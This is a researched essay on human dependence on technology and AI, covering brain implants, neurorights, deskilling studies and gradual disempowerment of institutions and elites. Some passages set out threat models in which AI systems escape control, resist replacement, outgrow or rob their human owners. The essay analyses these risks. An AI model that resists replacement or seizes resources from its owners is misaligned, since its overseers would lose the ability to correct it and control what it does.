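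Asking who decides what the device does is more informative. Leggett's implant gave a warning, and she chose whether to take the drug. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* describes a woman with depression whose implant monitors her brain activity and, without any decision from her, stimulates her brain when that activity crosses a threshold. She may be very glad of this, since several antidepressants had failed her. But whoever sets the threshold has some control over her mood, and if a supplier changed it in a software update, she might take the effect to be just how she felt that day.

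### Is the implant part of the person?

On one view, merging would end dependence by making the machine part of the user. People don't usually say that someone depends on her own memory, and it may seem just as odd to say that she depends on a machine that has become part of her mind.

Clark and Chalmers also imagine someone deciding whether shapes on a screen will fit into slots, as in the video game *Tetris*. She can rotate a shape in her head in about a second, or press a button to rotate it on the screen in about a third of a second. In the future, she might have an implant that rotates it as fast as the computer does. Most people would count the implant's work as part of her thinking. Clark and Chalmers argue that the button does the same job and shouldn't be treated differently just because it is outside her skull.

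The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa reply that this confuses being connected to a mind with being part of one. They joke about a pencil that thinks two plus two makes four because it is coupled to a mathematician. The objection is strong for a pencil and reasonably strong for Otto's notebook, which only stores marks until he reads them. It is weaker for an implant that exchanges signals with neurons all day, though this exchange alone doesn't prove the device is thinking.

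"We became one," Leggett says of her implant in *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*. The philosophers Guido Cassinadri and Marcello Ienca agree, because the implant was permanently connected to her, she trusted it and she relied on it to function. If they are right, removing it was more like injuring her than like a company taking back its property. *An Intuitive, Abductive Argument for a Right against Mental Interference* considers the objection that, on the extended mind view, tearing a page out of someone's diary would count as interfering with her mind. Perhaps it should count in Otto's case, since he relies on his notebook to remember things.

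Calling the implant part of Leggett would not have made her independent, because the implant, unlike her memory, depended on a company. A company that supplies batteries and updates for part of someone's mind has more power over that person than it would if the device were only a tool.

### Would it still be the same person?

The philosopher Susan Schneider argues in *Artificial You* (2019) that replacing enough of the brain might end the person. She objects to an assumption often made by enthusiasts for merging, that a person is a pattern of information and would survive on any hardware running it. Her objection is that a pattern can exist in two places at once. She uses Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, in which a man with a dangerous brain condition has his mind copied into an android, then finds himself still in his old body while the android leaves to live his life. Both have the pattern,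 but one man can't be two separate people. Survival must therefore require something more than the pattern, possibly that the same brain continues to exist.

Replacing a brain piece by piece doesn't create a second copy of the person, but Schneider doubts that this makes it safe. Nobody knows how much of the brain a person could replace and still survive, or whether chips can be conscious. She does not claim to have proved that merging is fatal, but she recommends humility about the metaphysics, and this uncertainty is a strong reason for caution when a mistake would mean death.

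David Chalmers offers a reply in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). In his example, surgeons replace 1 per cent of a man's brain each month with circuits that do exactly the same work. He wakes each time with the same memories and character, and it is hard to believe that any single operation kills him. After a hundred months he has no biological brain left, but he didn't die in any of those months. The argument assumes that the circuits can support consciousness, which Schneider doubts. It also assumes that a series of harmless changes can't add up to a fatal one, though small changes often do add up, as when a man goes bald one hair at a time.

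The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that people should care whether their memories, intentions and character continue, not whether they remain strictly the same person. On his view, the android could give the man in the novel much of what he wanted from survival, though that is little help to the man left behind in the old body.

Even if Chalmers is right and the man survives, he becomes extremely dependent on the circuits. After one month, he could probably manage if they failed. After a hundred months, he has no biological brain to fall back on, and a supplier that stopped making replacement parts would be letting him die. Gradual replacement may be the safest way to remain the same person, but he can't go back afterward, much as the mitochondrion could not return to living on its own after losing its genes.

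### What the law protects

Some lawyers and ethicists want to protect people like Leggett with "neurorights", human rights that cover the brain and mind. Ienca and the legal scholar Roberto Andorno proposed four: cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. The law scholar Jan Christoph Bublitz replies that existing rights, such as privacy and bodily integrity, cover most of the threats.

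Chile went furthest, amending its constitution in 2021 to require that the law give special protection to brain activity and information obtained from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had championed the change, then sued the American company Emotiv over a headset that recorded his brain's electrical activity. Emotiv stored the data on its own servers, and he could not export his records without a paid licence. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered the company to delete his data and told the health and customs authorities to examine the product.

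The ruling shows that a court can enforce such rights against a supplier. But Girardi wanted a company to stop keeping his brain data, while an abandoned patient wants a company to keep supporting an implant. A right to mental integrity might have helped Leggett refuse the operation, and Cassinadri and Ienca argue in a summary of their work on her case that neurorights also support a duty to maintain devices like hers. No Chilean court has established that duty, and a bankrupt company could hardly fulfill it.

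UNESCO adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It sets out principles to protect mental integrity and cognitive liberty, but it is not a treaty, so an implant user can't sue a company for breaking it.

The rules introduced in 2026 leave the same gap. Connecticut extended its privacy law to neural data from July, which restricts what companies may do with brain recordings but does not require them to supply parts. China issued guidelines in January for the ethical review of brain-computer interface trials, and in March it approved NEO, an implant that helps paralysed people use their hands, for ordinary clinical use. Zhao and Lin find that China's guidelines deal carefully with consent before the operation but not with a patient who later wants to keep a device she had agreed to give up. They propose treating withdrawal from a trial and removal of the implant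 as separate decisions. Hubei province has set a price of 3,139 yuan for removal, and Zhao and Lin worry that hospitals will tend to remove implants unless there is a similar arrangement for keeping them.

Ordinary medical-device law is more relevant to the problem but does not solve it. Akodad and colleagues report that the European Union requires manufacturers to give six months' notice before withdrawing a device, but does not require them to keep it available. The United States does not require manufacturers to keep supplying devices approved under its humanitarian scheme for rare conditions, which is how the Argus II reached the American market.

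Kouvas and colleagues suggest more practical safeguards. Companies could pay into a fund for long-term support, use standard components that other firms can repair, and deposit their designs and software where a successor could get them. These measures would give the user alternatives to the manufacturer, which in Emerson's terms directly reduces her dependence. They could also still work after the manufacturer went bankrupt, unlike a court order against it.

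## How could an elite that does not merge come to depend on machines?

A company director who has no implant and rarely uses a chatbot can still come to depend on AI through the company she runs. If AI systems set its prices, choose its suppliers and write its plans, and nobody on the staff can do those jobs any more, she can't run the company without AI. The same could happen to a minister or a general.

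*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how a whole society might come to depend on machines. It describes people losing influence step by step as institutions stop needing them, without anyone suddenly seizing power. The paper is mainly about ordinary citizens, but much of its argument also applies to the people in charge.

### Why institutions serve people

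People steer institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions also serve people because they need people to function. That need is easy to overlook because it has existed in every society so far.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and workers' pay has been about 60 per cent of national output for over a century. Cafés sell the coffee people like because people have wages to spend, and firms pay those wages because they need people's work. If AI does the work instead, workers receive a smaller share of output, and firms have less reason to make what workers want. In the milder version, people live comfortably on shares or government payments while more and more of the economy serves other purposes. AI businesses outbid people for land and energy in the harsher version, and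 some necessities become unaffordable while the economy booms.

Culture has depended on people too, because ideas needed human minds to spread. A destructive ideology that ruined a community tended to disappear with it, which limited the damage. An idea that AI systems wrote, selected and passed on would face no such limit. The evidence for this is thin so far. The paper's example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in later models' training data, and some other companies' models now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and it spread largely because people found it fascinating.

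Harari argues that governments had a similar reason to look after people, because they needed soldiers and workers. They have also needed taxpayers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future government that lives on taxes from AI companies to today's oil states, which need less from their citizens and so can listen to them less. Such a government might also replace police and soldiers, who can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, with machines.

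Kulveit and colleagues argue that using a healthy institution to correct a failing one can shift the problem from one to the other. For example, if voters made the government tax AI companies and share out the money, citizens would live on payments from a state that no longer needed their taxes. They would depend on the state more and have less power over it. Meanwhile, the companies could spend their growing profits on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades, and the resulting favourable laws and public opinion would help them grow further. Each institution that needed people less would make it easier for the others to do the same.

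These feedback loops are plausible, but the paper does not estimate how strong they would be. Pensioners are a partial counterexample. Most do little paid work and many live largely on state payments, yet politicians in democracies court them because they vote. But pensioners live in societies that still need workers, and most workers expect to become pensioners. It's hard to say how long votes would continue to influence politicians in a country where hardly anybody worked.

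### An insurance company in five steps

Elites have always depended on the people below them, although they seem safer because the law requires their signatures and they can give orders. A dictator needs officers, clerks and police, any of whom might take bribes or plot against him. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to appeal to governments partly because an AI they can control won't do either. A dictator who replaced his officials with AI would have fewer plots to worry about, but he couldn't govern without the AI, and he would have lost the people who might have told him that a plan was foolish.

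The paper says less about elected politicians, but it suggests that they might still formally make the decisions while asking AI which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. The example of a made-up company shows how people in charge could come to rely on AI in this way without ever choosing to.

Suppose an insurer gives 10,000 quotes a day to households and small businesses. Its 200 underwriters, who judge risks and set prices, can each handle 50 quotes a day. The insurer starts using AI to draft the quotes and the papers for board meetings. The underwriters correct the quotes, and the directors debate the papers. If the company gave up AI at this stage, it would lose only some time.

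Then the AI starts to recommend prices, and the underwriters approve or change them. The recommendations are usually good, so the underwriters change fewer each month. The directors see profits rise and begin to ask why they are paying people to approve the AI's prices.

Next they let the AI issue ordinary quotes by itself and refer only unusual ones to a person. Quotes now cost almost nothing, so the company gives 40,000 a day. All 200 underwriters still work there and are as skilled as ever, but without AI they could handle only a quarter of the business. The directors read summaries that the AI writes of its own work.

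After that, the company stops hiring trainees. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment, which happens when firms and workers stop investing in a skill because they expect machines to take it over, sometimes well before the machines can. Ten years later, the company has 20 underwriters left, and the only practical way for a director to check whether the prices are sound is to ask another AI system.

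Finally, everyone who deals with the company adapts to the way it works. Customers expect their AI agents to get a quote within seconds. The firms that insure the insurer set their own prices from its live data, and the regulator approves its AI model instead of examining its prices. The directors can still vote to switch the AI off, but 20 people can give only 1,000 quotes a day, 2.5 per cent of the total, so doing that would close nearly all of the company.

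This can happen even if the directors are sensible and the AI is not hostile. The directors keep their titles, salaries and legal powers throughout. Their shares might protect their wealth, but they can own a company without knowing whether its prices make sense. They could perhaps bargain over the fee by threatening to move to another AI supplier. But they let most of the people who knew how to judge risks well retire, so they lack the knowledge to bargain over how the AI judges them.

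Few directors could ever price a policy themselves, but they used to be able to ask an outside underwriter to check the work, or hire a replacement. Similarly, a hospital's board can't check a surgeon's technique, but that doesn't put the surgeons in charge, because the board can ask a surgeon from another hospital and find a replacement if it has to. If every insurer has gone through the same five steps, there may be no experienced underwriters left to ask or hire.

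### Why the directors might not stop

The directors might foresee all this and carry on anyway. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that companies that let AI guide their decisions will beat those that refuse. Once AI sets the pace of business, a company needs more AI to keep up with events, and its staff lose the skills they would need to take back control. Armed forces face the same pressure, because a country that removed AI from its military would be weaker than one that kept it. Control passes to machines through what Hendrycks and colleagues call "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions".

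Cautious companies don't always lose to their competitors, though. Suppose that having people check every quote adds 5 per cent to the insurer's costs, and a rival skips the checks. The insurer can afford to keep checking if this prevents at least that much in losses from bad policies, and it will beat its rival if the AI makes frequent and expensive mistakes. Checking loses money when the mistakes are rare, take years to show up or fall on somebody else. Many mistakes in insurance are like this. For example, a company that charges too little for flood cover can look very successful until there is a flood.

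The pressure also varies a good deal between institutions. A defence ministry has foreign rivals, so it has less choice than a ministry that issues fishing licences. The licensing ministry has no rival to take its customers and could keep its human staff for decades if taxpayers put up with the cost.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities, which they expect to keep improving quickly. If they are right, an insurer might take thirty years to make changes that its AI could have handled in three, because of old contracts, cautious regulators and managers who like having staff. That would give people much more time to notice a problem, but it would not necessarily change the outcome. A slow organisation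 can take the most damaging step, letting a generation of experts retire without successors, as easily as a fast one.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare dependence on AI to dependence on power grids, which nobody can shut off without enormous harm. The grid is good evidence that dependence can be very hard to undo, but it also shows that people can depend completely on a machine without losing control. Rich countries have been unable to do without electricity for generations, and their governments and companies still make their own decisions. The danger comes when people also can't tell whether the machine is doing its job well. An engineer with a meter can check that a grid is supplying the right voltage, and the grid doesn't decide what a factory should produce. An AI that prices insurance does make choices for the company, and checking them takes the skill that the company has stopped paying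 for.

### Do people lose the skills?

In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call it "enfeeblement" when people come to depend on AI for mental tasks they used to do themselves. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works.

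Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopies in late 2021. The doctors then had AI on some days but not others, so the study could compare examinations done without it in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had worked in medicine for an average of nearly 28 years. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of the 648 patients they examined without it afterwards. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more people.

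That is a large drop in three months, and it may not all be due to AI. The patients in the second group were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a decline, but they did not randomly assign doctors to use AI. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect how much they find. The number of advanced adenomas, the more worrying kind, hardly changed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, mentions seasonal variation as another possible explanation and found no other study with direct evidence that doctors had lost skill.

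A later Norwegian trial had a different result. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted patients with at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
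|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more while they had AI. Once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. The Norwegian odds ratio for experienced doctors was 0.93 (plausible range 0.76 to 1.12), where 1 means no change and lower numbers mean that doctors found less. The Polish estimate was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). The ranges overlap, but the two studies counted different things, and some of the inexperienced Norwegians did fewer than thirty examinations in the last phase. On this evidence, experienced doctors may lose a little skill or none.

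People who are still learning may have more to lose. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a randomised trial with about a thousand secondary-school mathematics students. Those who had a basic GPT-4 tutor did 48 per cent better on practice problems, but in a later exam without AI they scored 17 per cent lower than students who had never had it. The effect depends heavily on how people use AI. In another trial in the same review, 968 people practised empathic communication themselves while AI assessed and guided them, and they improved by 0.98 standard deviations, a large effect, on most measures.

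*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested people on logic puzzles without help, then with the option of asking AI, then without help again. Those who had asked for help did worse in the last test, and people asked more often when help was cheaper. Those who asked may already have been struggling, so the mathematics trial is better evidence that AI causes the loss of skill. The finding about price is still worrying for offices, where employees pay nothing for AI help.

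Selection may protect some elites from becoming dependent on machines. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Among most users, those with stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, but this was not true of users who had been on teams for two elite contests, the ICPC and the IOI. One explanation is that contests that forbid AI select people who use it to practise and exclude people who use it to avoid practising. An insurer could do the same by testing its underwriters without AI before promoting them, but shareholders rarely set exams for directors.

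People can lose a skill without losing control. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation. She is no worse off unless she needed the lost skill to see the world accurately or to act on her own values. The study, by researchers at the AI company Anthropic and elsewhere, looked for this more serious kind of loss in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. An automated tool rated whether each conversation might lead the user to form false beliefs, hand moral judgements to the AI, or act against their own values.

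Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, conversations that could seriously distort someone's picture of reality, made up fewer than one in a thousand. The problems were concentrated in personal matters such as relationships. Some users asked for the exact words to send to a partner, sent them, and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, but the kinds of users giving feedback may have changed.

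Users also rated these conversations more favorably than usual. This suggests that people may not notice when they are giving away too much, because it may feel like good service at the time. But an immediate rating can't show what the user will think a year later, and some users who sent the scripted messages did notice.

The one-in-a-thousand figure can't be applied to governments, because a minister's exchanges with her department's AI would be very different from a private chat about a break-up. The skill studies also measure individuals, but an organisation can lose a skill even if every individual keeps it, as the insurer did by letting its underwriters retire. And studying people for a few months with a new tool can't show what happens to those who have never worked without one.

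### Taking the decision back

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) is mostly about catastrophes, but it also considers organisations that keep the legal right to switch an AI off but have no workable way to carry on without it. Its test for this kind of dependence is whether people can reverse the delegation in practice. To do so, they need enough information to see that something is wrong, enough time to respond, and a way to stop the AI while essential work continues.

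The insurer's directors had the legal right at every stage. They easily passed the rest of the test when the AI only drafted quotes, but they were already struggling to pass it when the AI was issuing 40,000 a day, before any underwriters had left. Sienicki and Sienicki do not turn the test into a score, but a company could easily measure part of it by calculating what share of its business it could handle for a month without AI.

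Sienicki and Sienicki don't think the outcome is inevitable, and they recommend independent fallback systems, staff who keep their expertise, and rehearsed procedures for switching over. To be able to price a tenth of its quotes by hand, the insurer would need 80 underwriters instead of 20. The other 60 would be an expense with no visible benefit in most years, and a board under pressure from a cheaper rival tends to cut such expenses.

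Practice without AI might not be enough either. The Polish doctors regularly worked without AI, and if their results really declined, that practice did not prevent the decline. The Norwegian results are more encouraging because those doctors stopped using AI altogether and did about as well as before.

The law could remove the competitive disadvantage by requiring every insurer to keep enough staff. Aviation, medicine and nuclear power have regulators and professional standards that developed from experience with danger, so it's reasonable to expect something similar for AI. Sienicki and Sienicki accept this but warn that institutions can improve and still fall behind if the technology changes faster. Kulveit and colleagues add that the more money such a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get round it. An insurer might move its pricing to a country without the rule, or keep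 80 underwriters on the payroll but give them no pricing work.

Even the insurer that has let nearly everyone go could still regain its independence. It could hire trainees and have the remaining 20 underwriters teach them, perhaps with AI as a coach, as in the communication trial. This might take five or ten years, and the company would have to start before the last underwriters retired. It would have to keep using the AI in the meantime, so a way to check the AI's work would help.

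The obvious check is a second AI system from another supplier, which could work well for errors peculiar to one product. But Sienicki and Sienicki warn that several checks can fail together if they share a model, a source of data or a mistaken assumption. If both systems learned about floods from the same outdated records, they will agree on the wrong price. An experienced underwriter might have known that the river had flooded twice since those records were compiled, though she might also have used them herself.

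## Can a dependent elite keep its wealth and position?

An insurance director who can no longer run her company without AI still owns her shares in it. If the shares are enough to keep her rich and in charge, she has lost little by dismissing the underwriters. Writers on the economics of AI have disagreed since at least 2024 about whether ownership is enough. They disagree partly about wealth and partly about power, and an owner could keep one without the other.

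### The case that ownership is enough

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel start from Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality keeps growing because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past. Capital (everything productive apart from labour) has always needed people to use it, and a worker with two hands gains little from a third hammer. As the rich accumulated capital, each extra piece earned less and wages rose, which limited inequality. Owners of capital in developed countries have historically received between 20 and 40 per cent of national income.

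Machines that can do all the work would remove that check. A factory run by robots needs no workers, so it stays useful however many other factories there are, and the owners' share of income rises towards 100 per cent. Wealth is already much more unequal than income. On the Gini scale, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means one person has everything, American incomes before redistribution score 0.42 and American wealth scores 0.75. The richest 1 per cent of households own 54 per cent of the publicly traded shares that households hold, and the bottom half own 1 per cent. Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini score for incomes might settle at around 0.95 even if everybody saved at the same rate. The highest on record for any country is South Africa's 0.63 in 2014.

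In practice some people would save more than others, and nobody could catch up by working. Without heavy taxes on capital, Trammell and Patel expect nearly everything to end up with the people who are richest when machines take over the work, or with their heirs. Such taxes would be hard to collect, because owners could build new robot factories in whichever country taxed them least.

Even on this account, the only winners are families who start rich, spend little and invest for the very long run. A family that squandered its fortune could never earn it back. Most homeowners would not be among the winners, because real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and a cheap house in Kansas City contributes nothing to an automated economy.

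*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (L Rudolf L, 2024) argues that outsiders would not overthrow these families, because AGI would make talent easy to buy. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can replace nearly all human labour.) Talent is surprisingly hard to buy today, because rich people struggle to recognise brilliant employees, and brilliant people often want to do something else. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX, and had billions to spend on it, but SpaceX became far more successful. With AGI, anyone who can pay for the chips can run copies of a brilliant AI, so newcomers would lose talent as their one advantage over people who are already rich. Rudolf's best case is a society like Norway, but much richer, more unequal and completely static, where people are important because of things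 like having an uncle who once worked at OpenAI.

Trammell has since qualified part of the argument. In a later Forethought essay, *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, he calls the step from full automation to owners out-earning workers "too quick", because people may want some things specifically from other people. If the rich insist on human nurses and live musicians, workers will keep some of the income, but that would hardly endanger the owners' position.

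### What happened to the landowners

The AI researcher Beren Millidge had already argued the opposite in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024). His main evidence is the landed aristocracy, which owned most of the capital and controlled most of the politics when the Industrial Revolution began. Within one or two centuries it was a minor force at best. In some countries its decline took a revolution, but in many others it declined peacefully, with its property rights intact.

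Millidge thinks landowners declined because they did not own the new forms of wealth. A landowner knew what a field would yield and could charge a rent that took nearly all of it, but he had no idea what a cotton mill would earn. Industrialists often began with a small loan, bought one mill or mine and reinvested the profits, so outsiders had few chances to buy in. The obvious remedy was to own a share of everything, but that was impossible then and is only partly possible now, because no fund holds every start-up.

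Small losses to newcomers also compound. Suppose that in each round of growth existing owners capture 99 per cent of the new wealth and newcomers keep 1 per cent. If every generation of owners loses share to the next in this way, the original owners hold only half of the economy after 69 rounds. Millidge guesses that existing owners capture less than half of the new wealth, and at exactly half the original owners would have about 3 per cent of the economy left after five rounds. Faster growth makes the rounds shorter, so their share would shrink sooner.

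Millidge expects human owners to grow much richer in absolute terms while their share of the economy shrinks towards zero. He points out that a modestly rich person with a country house probably lives better today than a powerful lord did several centuries ago.

The Industrial Revolution shows that one human elite can lose its place to another, which should worry today's billionaires, but it is weaker evidence than he suggests that humans as a group would lose out. Other people overtook the aristocrats, and the law let them keep what they made. If a machine builds the next century's equivalent of the railways, the profits will go to whoever holds the shares, and that will be a human unless the law allows machines to own things or some machines escape control. A few aristocrats also did extremely well. The dukes of Westminster are still among the richest people in Britain because London expanded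 onto their land.

Millidge's point about managers applies more easily to machines. Shareholders have long had trouble controlling the people who run their companies, because the managers know more and care more about that one business. An AI manager would also think faster than its owners and work in industries they didn't understand, which would threaten their power before it threatened their wealth.

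### Three per cent a year

A simple calculation shows how an elite could fall behind without anybody cheating it. Suppose that human owners spend 3 per cent of their wealth each year and reinvest the rest. Machine-run firms earn the same return, r, but reinvest everything. If the owners start with wealth W₀ and the firms with F₀, then after t years

W = W₀e^((r − 0.03)t) and F = F₀e^(rt)

and dividing one by the other gives

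W/F = (W₀/F₀) × e^(−0.03t)

After 50 years the last term is e^(−1.5), or about 0.22, so the ratio of the owners' wealth to the firms' has fallen to 22 per cent of its starting value. The return cancels out of this ratio, so a boom would not stop the decline. At a return of 5 per cent, the owners are 2.7 times as rich as at the start, but the firms are 12 times as rich.

| Years | Owners' wealth relative to the firms' (start = 100%) | Owners' share of all wealth, if they begin with 90% |
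|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 90% |
| 25 | 47% | 81% |
| 50 | 22% | 67% |
| 100 | 5% | 31% |
| 150 | 1% | 9% |

Human owners who start with 90% of all wealth would lose their majority after about 73 years if the machines' wealth grew about three percentage points faster each year. Machines could achieve this by saving more than people do, even if their investments performed no better. Trammell and Patel argue that the investors who save the most eventually own most of the wealth. They had families and charitable trusts in mind, but a firm with no shareholders to pay and no personal spending could save a larger share of its income than any family.

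The result changes if the owners also own those firms, because the firms' wealth is then part of the owners' wealth and there is no rival to fall behind. The firms can't reinvest everything, though, since the owners need money to spend. If that money comes from dividends, the whole economy grows a little more slowly and the owners still own all of it. If the owners instead sell 3 per cent of their remaining shares to outsiders each year, they will have 22 per cent of their original stake after 50 years, as before.

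Whether a dependent elite keeps its wealth and position therefore depends largely on who the outsiders are and whether shareholders can still demand a dividend. The insurer's AI might advise the board every year to keep the profits in the business. The directors could legally overrule it, but without their own experts they would be guessing. A shareholder might then be immensely rich on paper but receive only what the AI recommended paying out.

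### Who would honour the claim?

So far the courts have kept working. An owner who supplies no labour, skill or protection depends entirely on others to recognise her shares as hers. Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions* reports that the technology analyst Ben Thompson finds Trammell and Patel's picture contradictory because it combines machines that dominate everything with unchanged property law.

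Readers of the LessWrong post *On Owning Galaxies* disagreed about whether an elite could keep its wealth. One thought money could well survive, because the people who run AI companies and governments are rich themselves and nobody would have time to redesign society during the transition. Another asked why a superintelligence that could keep the universe should give it to humans, who had barely managed to build the superintelligence.

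Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* gives the most developed argument that machines would respect the property of humans who contribute nothing. Non-federal property in Alaska, he notes, is worth roughly a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could take it by amending the constitution, and would easily win a war over it. They leave it alone partly because they care about Alaskans, but mainly, he thinks, because taking it would make everyone else fear for their own property and badly damage the economy. AI systems that owned property would have the same reason not to rob humans, so Assadi proposes giving them property rights. In an interview, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he says this could work even if humans were "pure rentiers" whom no machine wanted to hire.

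Assadi accepts that the protection would fail in some circumstances. A single AI far ahead of everyone else could rob humans without worrying about frightening other owners. He puts the chance of a runaway improvement in AI software, which could put one AI that far ahead, at 5 to 10 per cent. AI systems that coordinated extremely well could also rob humans while reassuring one another that their own property was safe. He also discusses nineteenth-century Tasmania, where British colonists killed or removed a people with far simpler technology and took everything they had. In India, by contrast, some royal houses kept their lands through British rule and until 1948. He concludes that humans would be safest if AI systems developed gradually and joined human institutions early.

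Alaska may be too favorable a comparison, because Alaskans have two senators and plenty of oil. The argument is also much stronger against total seizure than against gradual losses. Governments often raise taxes on one group without making everyone else fear for their savings, and a tax on humans who do no work might not alarm working AIs.

Assadi's proposal also bears on the table, because machine-run firms can outgrow human owners only if the firms, or the AI systems that run them, can keep property for themselves, which Assadi wants to allow. Owners who accepted his proposal would reduce their risk of losing everything suddenly but make it much more likely that they gradually lost their lead.

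Rudolf and Millidge both think people will eventually have to change themselves to avoid this. Rudolf expects they will need augmentation, and Millidge hopes humanity can gain enough time to upload itself and merge with its AI systems. A dependent elite could at least afford to make these changes first, though uploading alone would not let it keep up with AI.

### Four elites that relied on others

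Ruling groups have often relied on servants more capable than themselves, or on an income that someone else guaranteed. Their histories give some idea of what protects a dependent elite.

The Merovingian kings ruled the Franks, mostly in what are now France and western Germany, from the fifth century. Each had a mayor of the palace, an official whose original job was to manage the royal household. By the end of the seventh century the mayors led the armies and made the important decisions. Einhard, Charlemagne's biographer, says the last kings sat on the throne with long hair and a beard and gave ambassadors answers that other people had taught them. He worked for the family that replaced them, so he may well have exaggerated.

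Even so, the powerless kings lasted for about sixty years, because only a Merovingian could be king. Rivals killed a mayor called Grimoald after he put his own son on a throne in the 650s. Charles Martel, a later mayor, ruled for four years with no king but never took the title. His son Pippin asked the pope whether it was right for a king to have no power. The pope, who needed a protector in Italy, replied that the man with the power should have the title. In 751 Pippin became king and sent the last Merovingian to a monastery.

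A legal title can therefore protect a helpless owner for a long time, until somebody with authority agrees to transfer it. Depending on an AI might be safer in one way than depending on a mayor of the palace, because an AI has no obvious reason to take the directors' titles and might leave them in place indefinitely. The people who supply the AI could still want those titles.

Egypt's Ayyubid sultans relied on mamluks, whom they bought as young slaves and trained as soldiers. Sultan al-Salih bought far more of them than his predecessors, because other troops had once deserted him while his mamluks stayed. They remained loyal until he died in 1249, during a French invasion, and then defeated the French. His son Turanshah arrived to take the throne and began giving the best posts to his own followers. The mamluks killed him in May 1250, and mamluk sultans ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered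 it in 1517.

Al-Salih had been right to trust his mamluks, but they were loyal to him personally, and he could not pass that loyalty on to his son Turanshah. An AI's makers could in principle train it to obey whoever legally inherits it and to accept replacement by a newer system, which is roughly what Turanshah threatened to do to the mamluks. An heir would then be safer than Turanshah was in 1250. But the training has to work the first time someone inherits or tries to replace an AI that controls the army.

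Japan's samurai lived on hereditary stipends, which their lords traditionally paid in rice. After more than two centuries of peace, Japan needed few of them as warriors, though many worked as officials. The government that took power in 1868 consisted largely of samurai, but it soon had to pay all the stipends, which took roughly a third of its revenue. In 1873 it introduced conscription, so it no longer needed a hereditary army either. In 1876 it converted the stipends into bonds. The interest was usually much less than the stipend, and rising prices soon reduced its value further. Thousands of samurai rebelled the next year, and the conscript army defeated them.

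The great lords received large bonds and mostly stayed rich. Ordinary samurai often became poor, though their education helped many of them find work as officials, teachers and policemen. Their case is probably the best comparison for people who would live on payments from an automated state. The government could end the samurai's income without hating them, because it had other uses for the money and could manage without them. Unlike that government, a vast machine economy might be able to keep everyone comfortable at almost no cost, which would weaken the motive to stop paying. But if the payments did stop, the recipients could not turn to jobs such as teaching, as many samurai did, because machines would already be doing them.

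Citizens of the Gulf oil states have kept their position. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates they are only about a tenth of the population, and foreigners do most of the work. For half a century, citizens have received well-paid government jobs, free health care and help with housing. Their control over the terms on which foreigners can stay protects them. A foreign worker usually needs an employer's sponsorship to stay, hardly ever becomes a citizen, and can expect to be deported for causing trouble. The workers come from many countries, so they would find it hard to organise, and employers can replace them with workers from elsewhere. The ruling families share the oil money partly because they want the other citizens' support. The states also have powerful allies. When Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, an American-led coalition drove its army out within seven months.

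The Gulf states are the best evidence that an elite can live on other people's work for generations. In Emerson's terms, their citizens have alternatives to any particular worker, who has few alternatives to them. An elite served by machines could have the same advantage if it used several competing AI suppliers and kept people who could switch off any of their systems. It would not have that advantage if one AI did all the work and also ran the police and the visa office.

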